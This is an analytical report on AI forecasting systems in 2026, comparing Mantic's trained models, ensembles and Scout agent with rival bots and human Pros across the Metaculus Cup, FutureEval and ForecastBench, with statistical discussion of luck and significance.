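In the Thinking Machines Lab post, Mantic measured how far each model's forecasts were from Gemini 3 Pro's. Most of the leading models were accurate but too similar to Gemini 3 Pro to add much. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception, and so was Mantic's trained model. Mantic then looked for the best combination of five forecasts, allowing more than one from the same model:

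| Model | Forecasts out of five | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trained by Mantic | 2 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 20% |

This mix outperformed every single model. Mantic measured each model's contribution by removing it and finding the best mix of the rest. Removing Grok 4 reduced performance the most, followed by removing the trained model. Other models could be removed with little or no loss. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining just those two brought little benefit.

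Mantic also tried mixes of three models, with weights that didn't have to match whole numbers of forecasts. The trained model got 56% of the weight when combined with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and 48% when combined with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The builder of nostreambot independently included Grok for the same reason, that its forecasts differ from those of other models.

The exact weights are less reliable than the general finding, because Mantic appears to have chosen the mix on the same questions it used to measure the score. With ten candidate models, there would be 2,002 ways to choose five forecasts if models can be repeated, so some mixes would do well partly by luck. It would be fairer to choose the weights on one set of questions and score them on another.

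Used alone, the trained model barely beat Gemini 3 Pro, but it made different mistakes. That is still the best argument for a company already running several leading models to train its own. Mantic doesn't say whether it used this mix of models in any tournament, and newer versions had probably replaced at least some of them by the summer of 2026.

### How large a team should be

Metaculus tests teams of whole bots by ranking the bots on one set of questions and then combining the forecasts of the best ones on another. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median forecast. In Spring 2026, a team of the top two bots did better than the top bot alone. Teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger ones began to do worse.

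The summer results were similar. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind the Pros, while a team of the ten best finished 0.26 behind. The larger deficit means the full team typically gave the correct outcome a probability about 11% lower than the Pros did, such as 62% instead of 70%. Teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten.

Metaculus adds bots to the team in order of rank, so each new member tends to be weaker than those already in it. Many of the bots also rely on the same few models and search services, which limits how much their errors can cancel out. Thirty equally good bots with different methods might well beat ten, so size alone is not the problem.

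The result doesn't mean that Mantic should combine exactly ten forecasts, because the models in its five-forecast mix all worked from Mantic's research, whereas each bot in Metaculus's teams did its own. The lesson for a builder is to check whether each added forecast improves the combined one, because a weak addition can make it worse.

### Scout, the agent of November 2026

Mantic's next training project produced an agent called Scout, which does its own research before forecasting. Mantic presented it in the November post at Thinking Machines Lab, eleven weeks after the Summer Cup resolved. Scout's base model, Inkling 2 Small, was not released until 5 November.

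Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, about five times as many as gpt-oss-120b. It uses only 17 billion of them at a time, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). This design, called a mixture of experts, keeps down the cost of running a large model by sending each piece of text through only a few parts of the network.

Mantic first needed more questions. It wanted numerical ones, and the main public sites seemed to have plenty, but few were useful:

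| Numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026 | Number left |
|---|---|
| All questions | 848,000 |
| After removing duplicates | 304,000 |
| After removing sport, weather and cryptocurrency prices | 6,600 |
| After removing what people will say, video views and next-day prices | 3,900 |

Because less than half a percent survived, Mantic built a system in which language models write questions from news reports. It generated 45,000 questions for training. One question was how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as still in the Persian Gulf by 30 June 2026.

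Training on generated questions can bias a model's forecasts. News mostly reports things that happened, so a poorly designed question generator might produce too many questions whose answer is yes, and a model trained on them would learn to overestimate the chance of change. Using questions with numerical answers reduces this risk, but the generator could still favour unusually high or low figures because those make the news. Mantic checked for such biases by testing Scout on questions from the public sites and on generated questions it had not trained on. Scout's scores rose on both, so the improvement was not limited to Mantic's own style of question.

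Mantic also changed the reward. A single outcome is a noisy guide to the quality of a forecast, because overconfidence often pays off on one question. Scout's reward therefore depends partly on the outcome and partly on a reference forecast from an ensemble of leading models, which Mantic ran on the same question with its own tools. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, a simple mix of this kind is

reward = λ × ln p(actual outcome) + (1 − λ) × expected value of ln p(outcome) according to the reference

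For example, if Scout forecasts 70% on a yes-or-no question, the reference is 60%, and λ is one half, then the reference part is 0.6 × ln(0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.3), or −0.70, whatever the outcome.

| | Outcome score alone | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.36 | −0.53 |
| Event does not happen | −1.20 | −0.95 |
| Difference due to the outcome | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The mixed reward halves the effect of luck, so Scout can learn more from each question. This may also have made it practical to train with the log score, which Mantic had avoided in March.

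The drawback is that Scout learns some of the reference's mistakes. If the evidence justifies 80% but the reference forecast is 60%, Scout gets the best expected reward by forecasting 70%. Random errors in the reference should do little harm over thousands of questions, because Scout cannot learn to predict them. Consistent errors are worse. If the leading models regularly underestimate company revenues, for instance, the reward encourages Scout to do so too. A higher λ would reduce this problem but bring back more of the noise.

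Scout roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost, on 200 numerical questions that Mantic had kept out of training. The questions came from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and Mantic's own platform, and every forecast date was after 15 September 2026. Fable can also run at higher effort, so this result doesn't show that Scout matches Fable's best performance.

The questions also had to resolve before Mantic published the results on 24 November, so none of the forecasts looked more than ten weeks ahead. Scout's accuracy over longer periods, including on its forecasts of 2027 company revenues, is still unknown.

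Scout's lower cost would make little difference in the Cup, where even daily forecasts are cheap for a startup. It matters more for the 100,000 company forecasts in Mantic's demonstration. If Fable cost $1.40 per forecast, those would cost $140,000, compared with about $9,300 using Scout, and the difference could determine whether a client buys them.

Scout may also be less useful in an ensemble than Mantic's March model, which learned only from outcomes and was valuable because its mistakes differed from those of the leading models. Scout learns partly from those models' forecasts, so its mistakes are likely to be more similar to theirs.

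## How the other leading bots were built

Mantic's main rivals in the Summer 2026 Cup have disclosed less about their bots than Mantic has. The designs they have described look broadly similar. Several agents do research, several models or runs produce forecasts, and a last step combines the forecasts. The designs differ mostly in where they get their evidence and how they combine the forecasts.

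### Laertes, Cassi and Preseen

Laertes led the Cup on 20 August, but neither de Neufville nor Alexander names its maker or describes its method. Alexander found that laertes and Mantic's bot were the only two from the spring Cup's top ten to be in the top ten again partway through the summer. Mantic's spring place was therefore somewhere from fourth to tenth. Laertes is missing from the top ten of Metaculus's separate Spring 2026 bot tournament. Its maker may have skipped that contest, entered under another name or done worse.

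Cassi is made by the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model reads their reasoning and gives the final answer. The institute published this in July 2026, during the Cup, and said Cassi's overall architecture had stayed the same since January, but that the way it gathers and organises information had improved.

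The reviewing model can weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, which an average can't do. If three models forecast 20%, 25% and 60%, their average is 35%. A reviewer might answer 22% if the 60% rests on an outdated article, or 55% if only the third model found that morning's news. It might also favor whichever argument sounds most confident.

There is little evidence for this step. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AIA Forecaster, a research system with a similar supervising model, did better than a single agent in two rounds of ForecastBench. But a plain average of several forecasts usually beats a single agent too. One prize-winning bot maker complained that the final-stage model was bad at being critical.

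Venia Veselovsky and Theo Summer founded Preseen. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) describes their product from an investor's viewpoint, so its praise needs discounting. A customer asks a question with a deadline and gets a probability about fifteen minutes later. Separate agents work from primary records, and the system reconciles their estimates.

Preseen keeps the agents separate so that they make different mistakes, which makes combining their estimates more useful. This may not work if all the agents run on the same language model, because they could misjudge the evidence in the same way. Agarwal does not name the models.

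Preseen also collects unusual data with crawlers, which are programs that copy information automatically. They cover government data services, satellite images, procurement records, diplomatic flights and enrolment at international schools. Agarwal says they picked up unusual Russian flight activity in December 2025 before anyone had written about it, but he doesn't mention any forecast that this improved. Such data would probably help more with a hedge fund's questions than with questions about the Pope's travel schedule.

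Agarwal says every resolved question gives Preseen another training example. This could mean that Preseen fine-tunes a model or that it only corrects the model's final probabilities. NeuronFeed, an AI product directory and a weak source, adds that Preseen updates its forecasts on schedules from daily to monthly and can produce full probability distributions for numerical questions.

Preseen runs at least two bots, Atlas and Chestnut, and has not explained how they differ. Chestnut was about 40th in the Summer Cup when Alexander checked in July, a few months after the company finished third in the spring.

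### Hobbyists and FutureSearch

The two unnamed bots in the August top ten need not have come from companies. In its Spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus ranked these six highest by total score:

| Place | Bot | Average points per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
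| 4 | Mantic | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| 6 | Cassi | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order could easily have been different. Still, hobbyists made up seven of the top ten bot makers and two of the top three, competing against at least three forecasting companies.

According to an overview published by its maker, GreeneiBot2 runs several kinds of research in parallel. AskNews supplies news, two Perplexity services and GPT-5 search the web, and a separate tool reads the pages that will be used to resolve the question. Any builder can pay to use these services. The bot forecasts each question several times and combines the results. For numerical questions it produces a full probability distribution, and it checks every forecast against Metaculus's rules before submitting it.

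Hobbyists also copy from one another. The code of nostreambot, which came 11th, is public. It takes the median of several leading models' forecasts and does its research with AskNews and Grok. Its method of drawing a smooth curve through the points of a numerical forecast comes from Panshul42, another open-source bot.

FutureSearch is harder to rank. In the spring bot tournament its average score was good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st. It is not in de Neufville's August top five. Alexander asked the commercial version whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. It answered after five minutes, citing 212 sources. The answer cost $8, nearly six times what the best prize-winning bots in the Fall 2025 tournament spent per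 question.

### Metaculus's own bots

Metaculus runs dozens of bots without these extra components, which provide a baseline for judging what the components add. Each bot uses one search, one model and a prompt of about 30 lines, and typically forecasts a question five times and combines the answers.

Metaculus's prompt gives the model the role of a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time. Metaculus has barely changed this text since 2024, so it is a useful baseline for comparison.

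*AI forecasting in 2026* gives the standard bots' places in three Cups. The last column adds the best place known for a company's bot in the same season.

| Season | Model | Place | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions | Company's bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 | Mantic, 8th |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 | Mantic, 4th |
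| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 | Preseen, 3rd |

The Gemini bot used the same model and news service in both 2025 seasons but moved up 14 places. Luck, the choice of questions and the other entrants can evidently move a bot that far. The companies' bots finished 19 to 30 places higher three times in a row, which is harder to attribute to luck.

The Cup rankings don't show how much the scaffolds helped, because Mantic and Preseen may have used better models than Metaculus did. A better comparison comes from the Fall 2025 bot tournament, where the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat Metaculus's plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the gap equaled roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress. The review's figure of nine months is in the middle of that range.

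If the same gap held over a Cup of 55 questions, it would come to between 275 and 605 points. Laertes had 661 points on 20 August, so a good scaffold could account for most of the difference between the top of the table and the middle. The estimate is probably too high for a typical scaffold, because it comes from the five bots that did best, and some of them will have been lucky.

### Models or scaffolds

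Early in 2025, the evidence seemed to favor the base model over the scaffold around it. Metaculus's plain o1 bot won the first-quarter bot tournament, ahead of every outside builder. Wilson and Bash concluded that the base model was the most important factor and that prompting and infrastructure added only marginal gains. They also noted that most participants had avoided o1 because it was expensive. The tournament had therefore mostly compared a plain bot using a strong model with elaborate bots using weaker ones, and Wilson and Bash said they couldn't tell how much a good scaffold would have added to o1.

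By the fall, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a leading model. grace_mclain (2026) reported in *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because models explain most of the differences in scores only when entrants use very different ones.

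Preseen's history fits both findings. According to Agarwal, Theo Summer first built a forecasting tool on GPT-4, but threw it away after deciding that its arithmetic errors made it worthless. In 2025 the same idea, rebuilt on newer models, won Metaculus's fall bot tournament. Scaffolding had not made up for GPT-4's weaknesses, but once the models were better, Preseen's scaffold was good enough to beat everyone else's.

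Metaculus's plain bots followed a roughly similar pattern. The highest-placed one won in the first quarter of 2025, then came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter, 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The clear drop came between the second quarter and the fall. The plain bots then held their relative position, as the last two places are both about a tenth of the way down the field.

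Newer models may also explain part of the outside builders' lead in the spring. Outside builders could switch models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1, and many of the bots ahead of it used GPT-5.4. But a newer model does not guarantee better forecasts, since Metaculus's GPT-5.2 bot scored lower than its GPT-5.1 bot.

Prompts are only one part of a scaffold, and probably a small one. Metaculus searched automatically for a better prompt for GPT-4.1, an older model, by rewarding forecasts close to the community prediction. In the live Fall 2025 tournament, the optimized prompt averaged 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the standard prompt. The following spring, the bot with the optimized prompt came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots, ahead of several newer models with the standard prompt. These results are too inconsistent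 to base a strategy on prompt optimization.

### What bot makers report

Metaculus asks bot makers after each season how they built their entries. The Fall 2025 survey covered 29 prize winners and 10 others. The Spring 2026 survey tested 33 features against the average scores of up to 42 bots. Several habits that looked valuable in the fall had no visible effect by the spring:

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 correlation with score |
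|---|---|---|
| Looks up similar questions | 34% of winners, none of the others | +0.34 |
| Calculates base rates rigorously | +0.38 correlation among winners | +0.02 |
| Caps extreme forecasts | +0.48 correlation among winners | −0.03 |
| Uses more research sources | +0.42 correlation | +0.19 |
| More hours of development | +0.08 correlation | +0.32 |

Looking up similar questions is the only feature in the table that seems clearly useful in both surveys, though the surveys described it differently. The fall version covered questions that had already resolved, which can give a forecaster a base rate. The spring version also included prediction markets, and a forecaster can copy the current forecast from a market that is still open.

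Winners in the fall also made more language model calls per question, with a median of about 28 against 7 for the others. In the spring, bots that made more calls again tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.20. Averaging several forecasts had a correlation of −0.19 with score, but this is probably weak evidence about averaging itself, because nearly every serious entrant does it and the few who don't are an unusual comparison group.

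*What AI forecasting strategy works best* found that no feature remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, four of the 33 features passed the usual 5% threshold. Only one or two should pass by luck if none has a real effect, so some of the four may have real effects, but the survey can't show which.

The strongest of the four was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, with a correlation of 0.42. The ten highest-scoring makers who answered all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Using one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models had no relationship with the score.

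Metaculus requires prize winners to complete the survey, so Mantic, which came fourth, presumably did. If so, its bot in that tournament used GPT-5.2 or later for at least part of its final forecast. Mantic has not confirmed this, and may have changed models before the Summer Cup.

The surveys also suggest why companies had not done much better than hobbyists. The top ten bots in Fall 2025 took anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work to build. Some effort was necessary, and everyone who reported 80 hours or more won a prize, but extra months of work beyond that did not reliably raise a bot's score. Most of a bot's ability comes from a model on which OpenAI or Google has already spent far more than any forecasting startup could.

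### The same question to different bots

The forecasts that Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch supplied to Bright Line Watch allow a rare direct comparison of the companies, but the companies made them at different times. Mantic produced its forecasts on 16 June 2026, Preseen on 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch between 7 and 27 July.

A forecast that an event will happen by a deadline should fall over six weeks even without any news, so Mantic and FutureSearch could publish different figures even if they agreed completely. If something important happened in early July, the gap could be much larger simply because only one company had seen the news.

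Alexander's test with FutureSearch and Preseen gives a tidier comparison, though without Mantic:

| Question | FutureSearch | Preseen |
|---|---|---|
| Will the rate of respiratory infections halve by 2040? | 7% | 8.8% |
| Will the US and China agree a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres? | 1% | 2.2% |

On the first question, a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the wording. FutureSearch reasoned that scientists would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, the products would have to reach the market in time, people would have to use them for a mild illness, and somebody would have to measure the result.

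FutureSearch did not publish a probability for each of these four steps. If each step had the same chance given the ones before it, FutureSearch's total of 7% would mean about 51% per step, and Preseen's 8.8% about 54%. So the two systems could have disagreed by only three percentage points at each step. The superforecaster's whole range corresponds to 47% to 56% per step. Long chains of conditions make small disagreements look bigger, and nobody can tell 51% from 54% with much confidence on a question like this.

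Preseen's and FutureSearch's forecasts are closer together in percentage points on the treaty question than on the infections question, but their scores could differ by more. If the treaty came about, Preseen would score 79 points more than FutureSearch, and if it didn't, about 1 point less. On the infections question, the gaps would be 23 points and 2 points.

Agreement between the two bots is weak evidence that either is right, because they could share the same mistake. Alexander rejected both treaty forecasts, arguing that these systems are not good at predicting such an unusual event.

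### What was Mantic's own

The table compares the designs as far as their makers or other sources have described them. It includes FutureSearch and GreeneiBot2 for comparison, though they are not known to have been among the leaders in the Summer Cup.

| Bot | Base models | Own training | Research | Form of the forecast | Ensemble | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic | Undisclosed for the Cup | Possible, unconfirmed | Several search agents, then a summary | Weighted scenarios with dates (March 2026 design) | Tested in experiments | Daily on a 2025 question |
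| Laertes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cassi | Several, undisclosed | Undisclosed | Sub-questions and filtered search | Undisclosed | Several models and a reviewer | Undisclosed |
| Preseen | Undisclosed | Learns from resolved questions, method undisclosed | Separate agents and its own crawlers | Probabilities and full distributions | Reconciles the agents' estimates | Daily to monthly |
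| FutureSearch | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Helper agents reading many pages | Probability with reasons | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GreeneiBot2 | GPT-5 for research, others undisclosed | Undisclosed | Several search services and screenshots | Probabilities and full distributions | Several runs | Undisclosed |
| Metaculus's bots | One, given in the bot's name | None | One news search | Stated probability | Five runs | Undisclosed |

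Most of Mantic's published design is common practice. Cassi also splits questions into parts, Preseen also runs separate agents, and nearly everyone combines forecasts. Training a model to forecast is less common, but the startup Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that it mixes its own trained models with commercial ones. FutureSearch stores pages for backtesting, which is similar to Mantic's use of dated databases.

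The way Mantic uses scenarios is the most likely difference between it and the other bots. Many bots consider scenarios, and even Metaculus's standard prompt requires two. In the spring survey, bots that used scenario analysis did no better than the rest, with a correlation of −0.10. But Mantic's March design calculates the probability from the scenarios' weights and dates, a step that none of the other bots' published descriptions includes. This step could explain some of Mantic's success on questions with deadlines, but Mantic has not published a test of it on its own.

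## How much the result shows

Mantic's record is good evidence that its system is among the strongest forecasters in the Cup. Finishing ahead of every human in one season is much weaker evidence that it forecasts better than the best humans, because a season has only about sixty questions and the Cup rewards persistence as well as judgment. Metaculus's more direct comparison of bots and Pros that summer ended in a near-tie.

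### Luck over sixty questions

The Cup leaderboard lists totals without margins of error, but FutureEval's results allow a rough estimate. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten bots with those of ten Pros on 99 questions. The bots averaged 1.25 points per question less than the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The width of that interval shows how much the gap varied from one question to the next:

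1. Half the width is 3.62 points. Dividing it by 1.98, the usual multiplier for a sample of this size, gives a standard error of about 1.8 points.
2. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for a single question.
3. Good and bad luck partly cancel over many questions, so the standard deviation of a total grows only with the square root of their number. Over sixty questions it comes to about 140 points.

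Two equally good entrants would therefore finish more than 140 points apart in about one season out of three.

On 20 August, Mantic was 88 points behind benshindel, the best-placed person, and 128 behind laertes. If forty questions had resolved by then, the gap between two equally good entrants would have a standard deviation of about 115 points. They would be at least 88 points apart 45% of the time and at least 128 apart 27% of the time. Luck alone could have produced a table like August's, because among ten equally good entrants the leader would be about 115 points ahead of fifth place on average, close to laertes's 128-point lead over Mantic.

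This estimate is rough because it comes from teams and from a different score. Combining a team's forecasts smooths out its members' individual mistakes, so luck probably affects single entrants more. Mantic's results on the same 99 questions suggest this too. Its average of 12.87 points had an interval from 4.69 to 21.05, which implies a standard deviation of 41 points per question, or about 320 over 60 questions. But that figure is too high for a contest between two leaders, because strong forecasters all gain points when most of the field misjudges a question, so the gaps between them change less.

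FutureEval scores one forecast per question, while the Cup averages scores over each question's lifetime, which should reduce the effect of luck somewhat. But several Cup questions may depend on the same war or election, so one surprise can affect them all.

The table uses both estimates to show how often the better of two entrants would finish ahead over sixty questions.

| True advantage per question | Luck of 140 points a season | Luck of 320 points a season |
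|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 67% | 57% |
| 2 points | 80% | 65% |
| 5 points | 98% | 83% |
| 10 points | Over 99% | 97% |

The Cup is good at separating strong forecasters from mediocre ones but poor at ranking the leaders, who may differ by only a point or two. Even with the lower estimate of luck, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point advantage would require about 650 questions. That is eleven Cups, or nearly four years at three seasons a year, and no bot builder keeps the same models that long.

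### Repeated high places

Summer 2026 was Mantic's fourth top-ten finish in a row, and luck is a poor explanation for all four. In each of the three earlier seasons, between 42 and 54 entrants answered most of the questions. If these regular entrants had all been equally good, and the summer field had included fifty of them, any particular one would have had about a 1 in 580 chance of finishing in the top ten all four times. The chance that at least one of the fifty would do so is only about 8%.

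Other entrants also stayed near the top slightly more often than luck would suggest. Alexander found two people from the spring top ten, benshindel and MarcosO, in the top ten again partway through the summer, along with laertes and Mantic. If the spring's 54 regulars had all been equally good, about two of the ten would have returned instead of four.

This makes it very likely that Mantic is better than the typical regular entrant. It doesn't show that Mantic is better than benshindel, who has also placed high more than once, or than Pros who rarely enter the Cup.

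In FutureEval's spring 2026 bot tournament, Mantic came fourth among the bots on 297 questions. On the 99 questions that Pros also answered, it came 19th on a joint leaderboard, behind eight other bots and all ten Pros. Mantic averaged 12.9 points per question, while individual Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. If Mantic had been exactly as good as the Pros, it would have had a one in eleven chance of finishing below all ten. This is some of the best evidence available about Mantic itself, and it suggests that in early 2026 its system was weaker than a Pro, at least when each had to give a single forecast.

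Mantic may have improved by the summer, since better models came out in between. The spring result still shows how the two contests can differ, because Mantic finished in the top ten of the Cup that same season.

Alexander reported in July that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the top bots and top people are equally good, so a bot wins half of all Cups, or that people are still ahead and a bot wins 15% of them. After one win by a bot, that person should raise the probability of the first view from 50% to 77%, which leaves almost a one-in-four chance that people are still ahead. If the winner was the other AI, the win is stronger evidence for bots in general than for Mantic.

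### Pros against bots

FutureEval gives a cleaner comparison than the Cup, because the Pros and bots answer the same questions and Metaculus scores the two teams directly against each other. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. The spring and earlier intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer interval is calculated from the p-value Wilson reported.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
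|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the correct outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it about 57%. By summer 2026, the typical difference was too small to notice. Wilson published the summer result on 1 December with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

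In the spring, the bots led the Pros by 3.47 points per question on numerical questions, but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus advises against putting much weight on these figures, since there were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones. The Pros did better on 64% of all questions, but the averages ended up close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

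Individual Pros still took the top four places on the summer's joint leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Wilson does not mention Mantic in the main findings, so it is unclear whether its system took part, but if it did, at least four Pros beat it.

One reason an AI can win the Cup is that few Pros enter it, whereas FutureEval pays ten Pros to answer its questions. A bot can therefore beat everyone who enters a Cup without being better than the best Pros.

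The Cup rewards frequent updates, so a system that only matches a Pro forecaster on any single prediction could still score better over a month because it reacts sooner.

The number of good bots matters too. Winning takes both skill and luck, so each additional strong bot is another chance for an AI to win. Bots held five of the top ten places in August. If those ten entrants had been equally good, a bot would have won half the time, and bots would have taken both of the top two places 22% of the time. Neither result requires the average bot to be better than the average Pro.

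Hindustan Times reprinted The Economist's report on the Cup under an accurate title, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Other top forecasters were still ahead of AI in FutureEval.

It is also too early to tell whether the bots will pull ahead. The change from −1.25 in the spring to −0.26 in the summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that such events are partly unpredictable and that skilled people may already be near the limit. Their prediction would gain support if bots stopped improving at about the Pros' level. The Cup result fits their view and the opposite one about equally well, because a small lead in one season does not show whether a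 large one is possible. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasters with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from templates and statistics such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and takes "market" questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and two similar sites. The market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

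In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi, one of Mantic's rivals in the Cup, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched them on dataset questions in May. The institute does not name Mantic among the leading systems, so the finding supports the general claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters but is little evidence about Mantic's system.

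The institute calls the top systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. To test this, it calculated how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one it observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This would happen 41% of the time for Cassi's system, 15–16% for xAI's and 14% for Google DeepMind's. These percentages are too high to rule out equal accuracy.

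Failing to rule out equal accuracy is different from showing it, because a test with few questions has wide margins of error and may not distinguish forecasters who really do differ. In the fourth quarter of 2024, for example, the bots in FutureEval trailed the Pros by 8.9 points per question, but the difference was not significant because the interval just included zero. The Pros then won clearly in each of the next two quarters, so it would have been wrong to read the earlier result as parity. The summer 2026 interval is also wide enough to include a true gap of five points per question in either direction, which would come to 300 points over a sixty-question Cup.

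The strongest support for parity is that the best bots came close to the best people in three separate tests: FutureEval, ForecastBench and the Cup. But ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparisons with them on newer questions rely on a statistical estimate that becomes less reliable with time. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

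Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises two more objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a business reason to doubt that machines have caught up, but its points can be checked. The first is that some market questions can be answered mostly from data. For example, a program can use a sports database to estimate whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Success on such questions may not carry over to forecasting a new diplomatic crisis.

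The second is that a system can do well on ForecastBench by copying the market's current price, which forecasters are shown. Good Judgment points to a correlation of 0.994 between market prices and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, so those forecasts could reflect very little of the model's own judgment.

*The copier line* found that a forecaster that always repeated the market price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's market questions, and that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse. Some of the other 85 scored higher, but none, human or machine, by enough to rule out luck. If the superforecasters haven't demonstrably improved on the market price, a system can match them without improving on it either.

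The published scores are also hard to compare across dates. The superforecasters' underlying result had not changed since July 2024, yet their published score fell by 4.7 points in four months because the benchmark's scale changed. A very small lead in one month may therefore mean little, and a rise or fall over time may not reflect a change in skill.

### Beating prediction markets

Bot makers sometimes offer trading profits as further proof. The founder of one startup told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Alexander identifies the company as Preseen and believes the story.

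Such a profit shows something different from a high place in the Cup, because a trader chooses which markets to enter and can ignore every price that looks about right. A bot in the Cup gets no points for skipping a question, so it has to answer even when it has no advantage. An AI that searches hundreds of markets a week can find the few with bad prices, and Alexander thinks this speed explains much of the profit. People can find bad prices too, but each one may take them hours, and they can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects.

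That also limits how much the profits can grow. The founder did not expect to repeat them, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. An advantage in small, neglected markets may disappear in busy ones, where many traders have already looked for mistakes.

People can beat markets as well. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters' and Polymarket's forecasts for 16 races from the day before the November election. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket. These scores count Alaska as a Democratic win, though the race was still too close to call. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

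Sixteen races on the same night are weak evidence, because a national swing moves many of them together. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. That race accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in the average score. The comparison does show that beating Polymarket on a set of questions doesn't prove an AI is better than the best human forecasters, because they can do it too.

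### Objections to the Cup as a test

Critics of the Cup result can point out that bots answer every question and the ranking adds up points. A person who averages 12 points on 45 questions gets 540, while a bot that averages 10 on 55 questions gets 550, so the better forecaster finishes lower. The bots' daily updates widen the gap further.

The ability to work without rest is not enough to get a bot to the top, however. Metaculus's standard bots have it too, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists them well below the leaders in all three Cups it covers. For a company that buys forecasts, a system that monitors the news constantly is also more useful than a person with slightly better judgment who checks once a week. The objection therefore weakens the claim that Mantic has better judgment much more than the claim that it provides better forecasts.

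Use of the community prediction is a more serious problem. The community prediction usually averages 14.8 peer-score points per question, which would come to about 590 points over forty questions, enough for third place in the Cup on 20 August. A bot that started from the community prediction and improved it slightly could therefore finish very high, with most of its score coming from people's forecasts.

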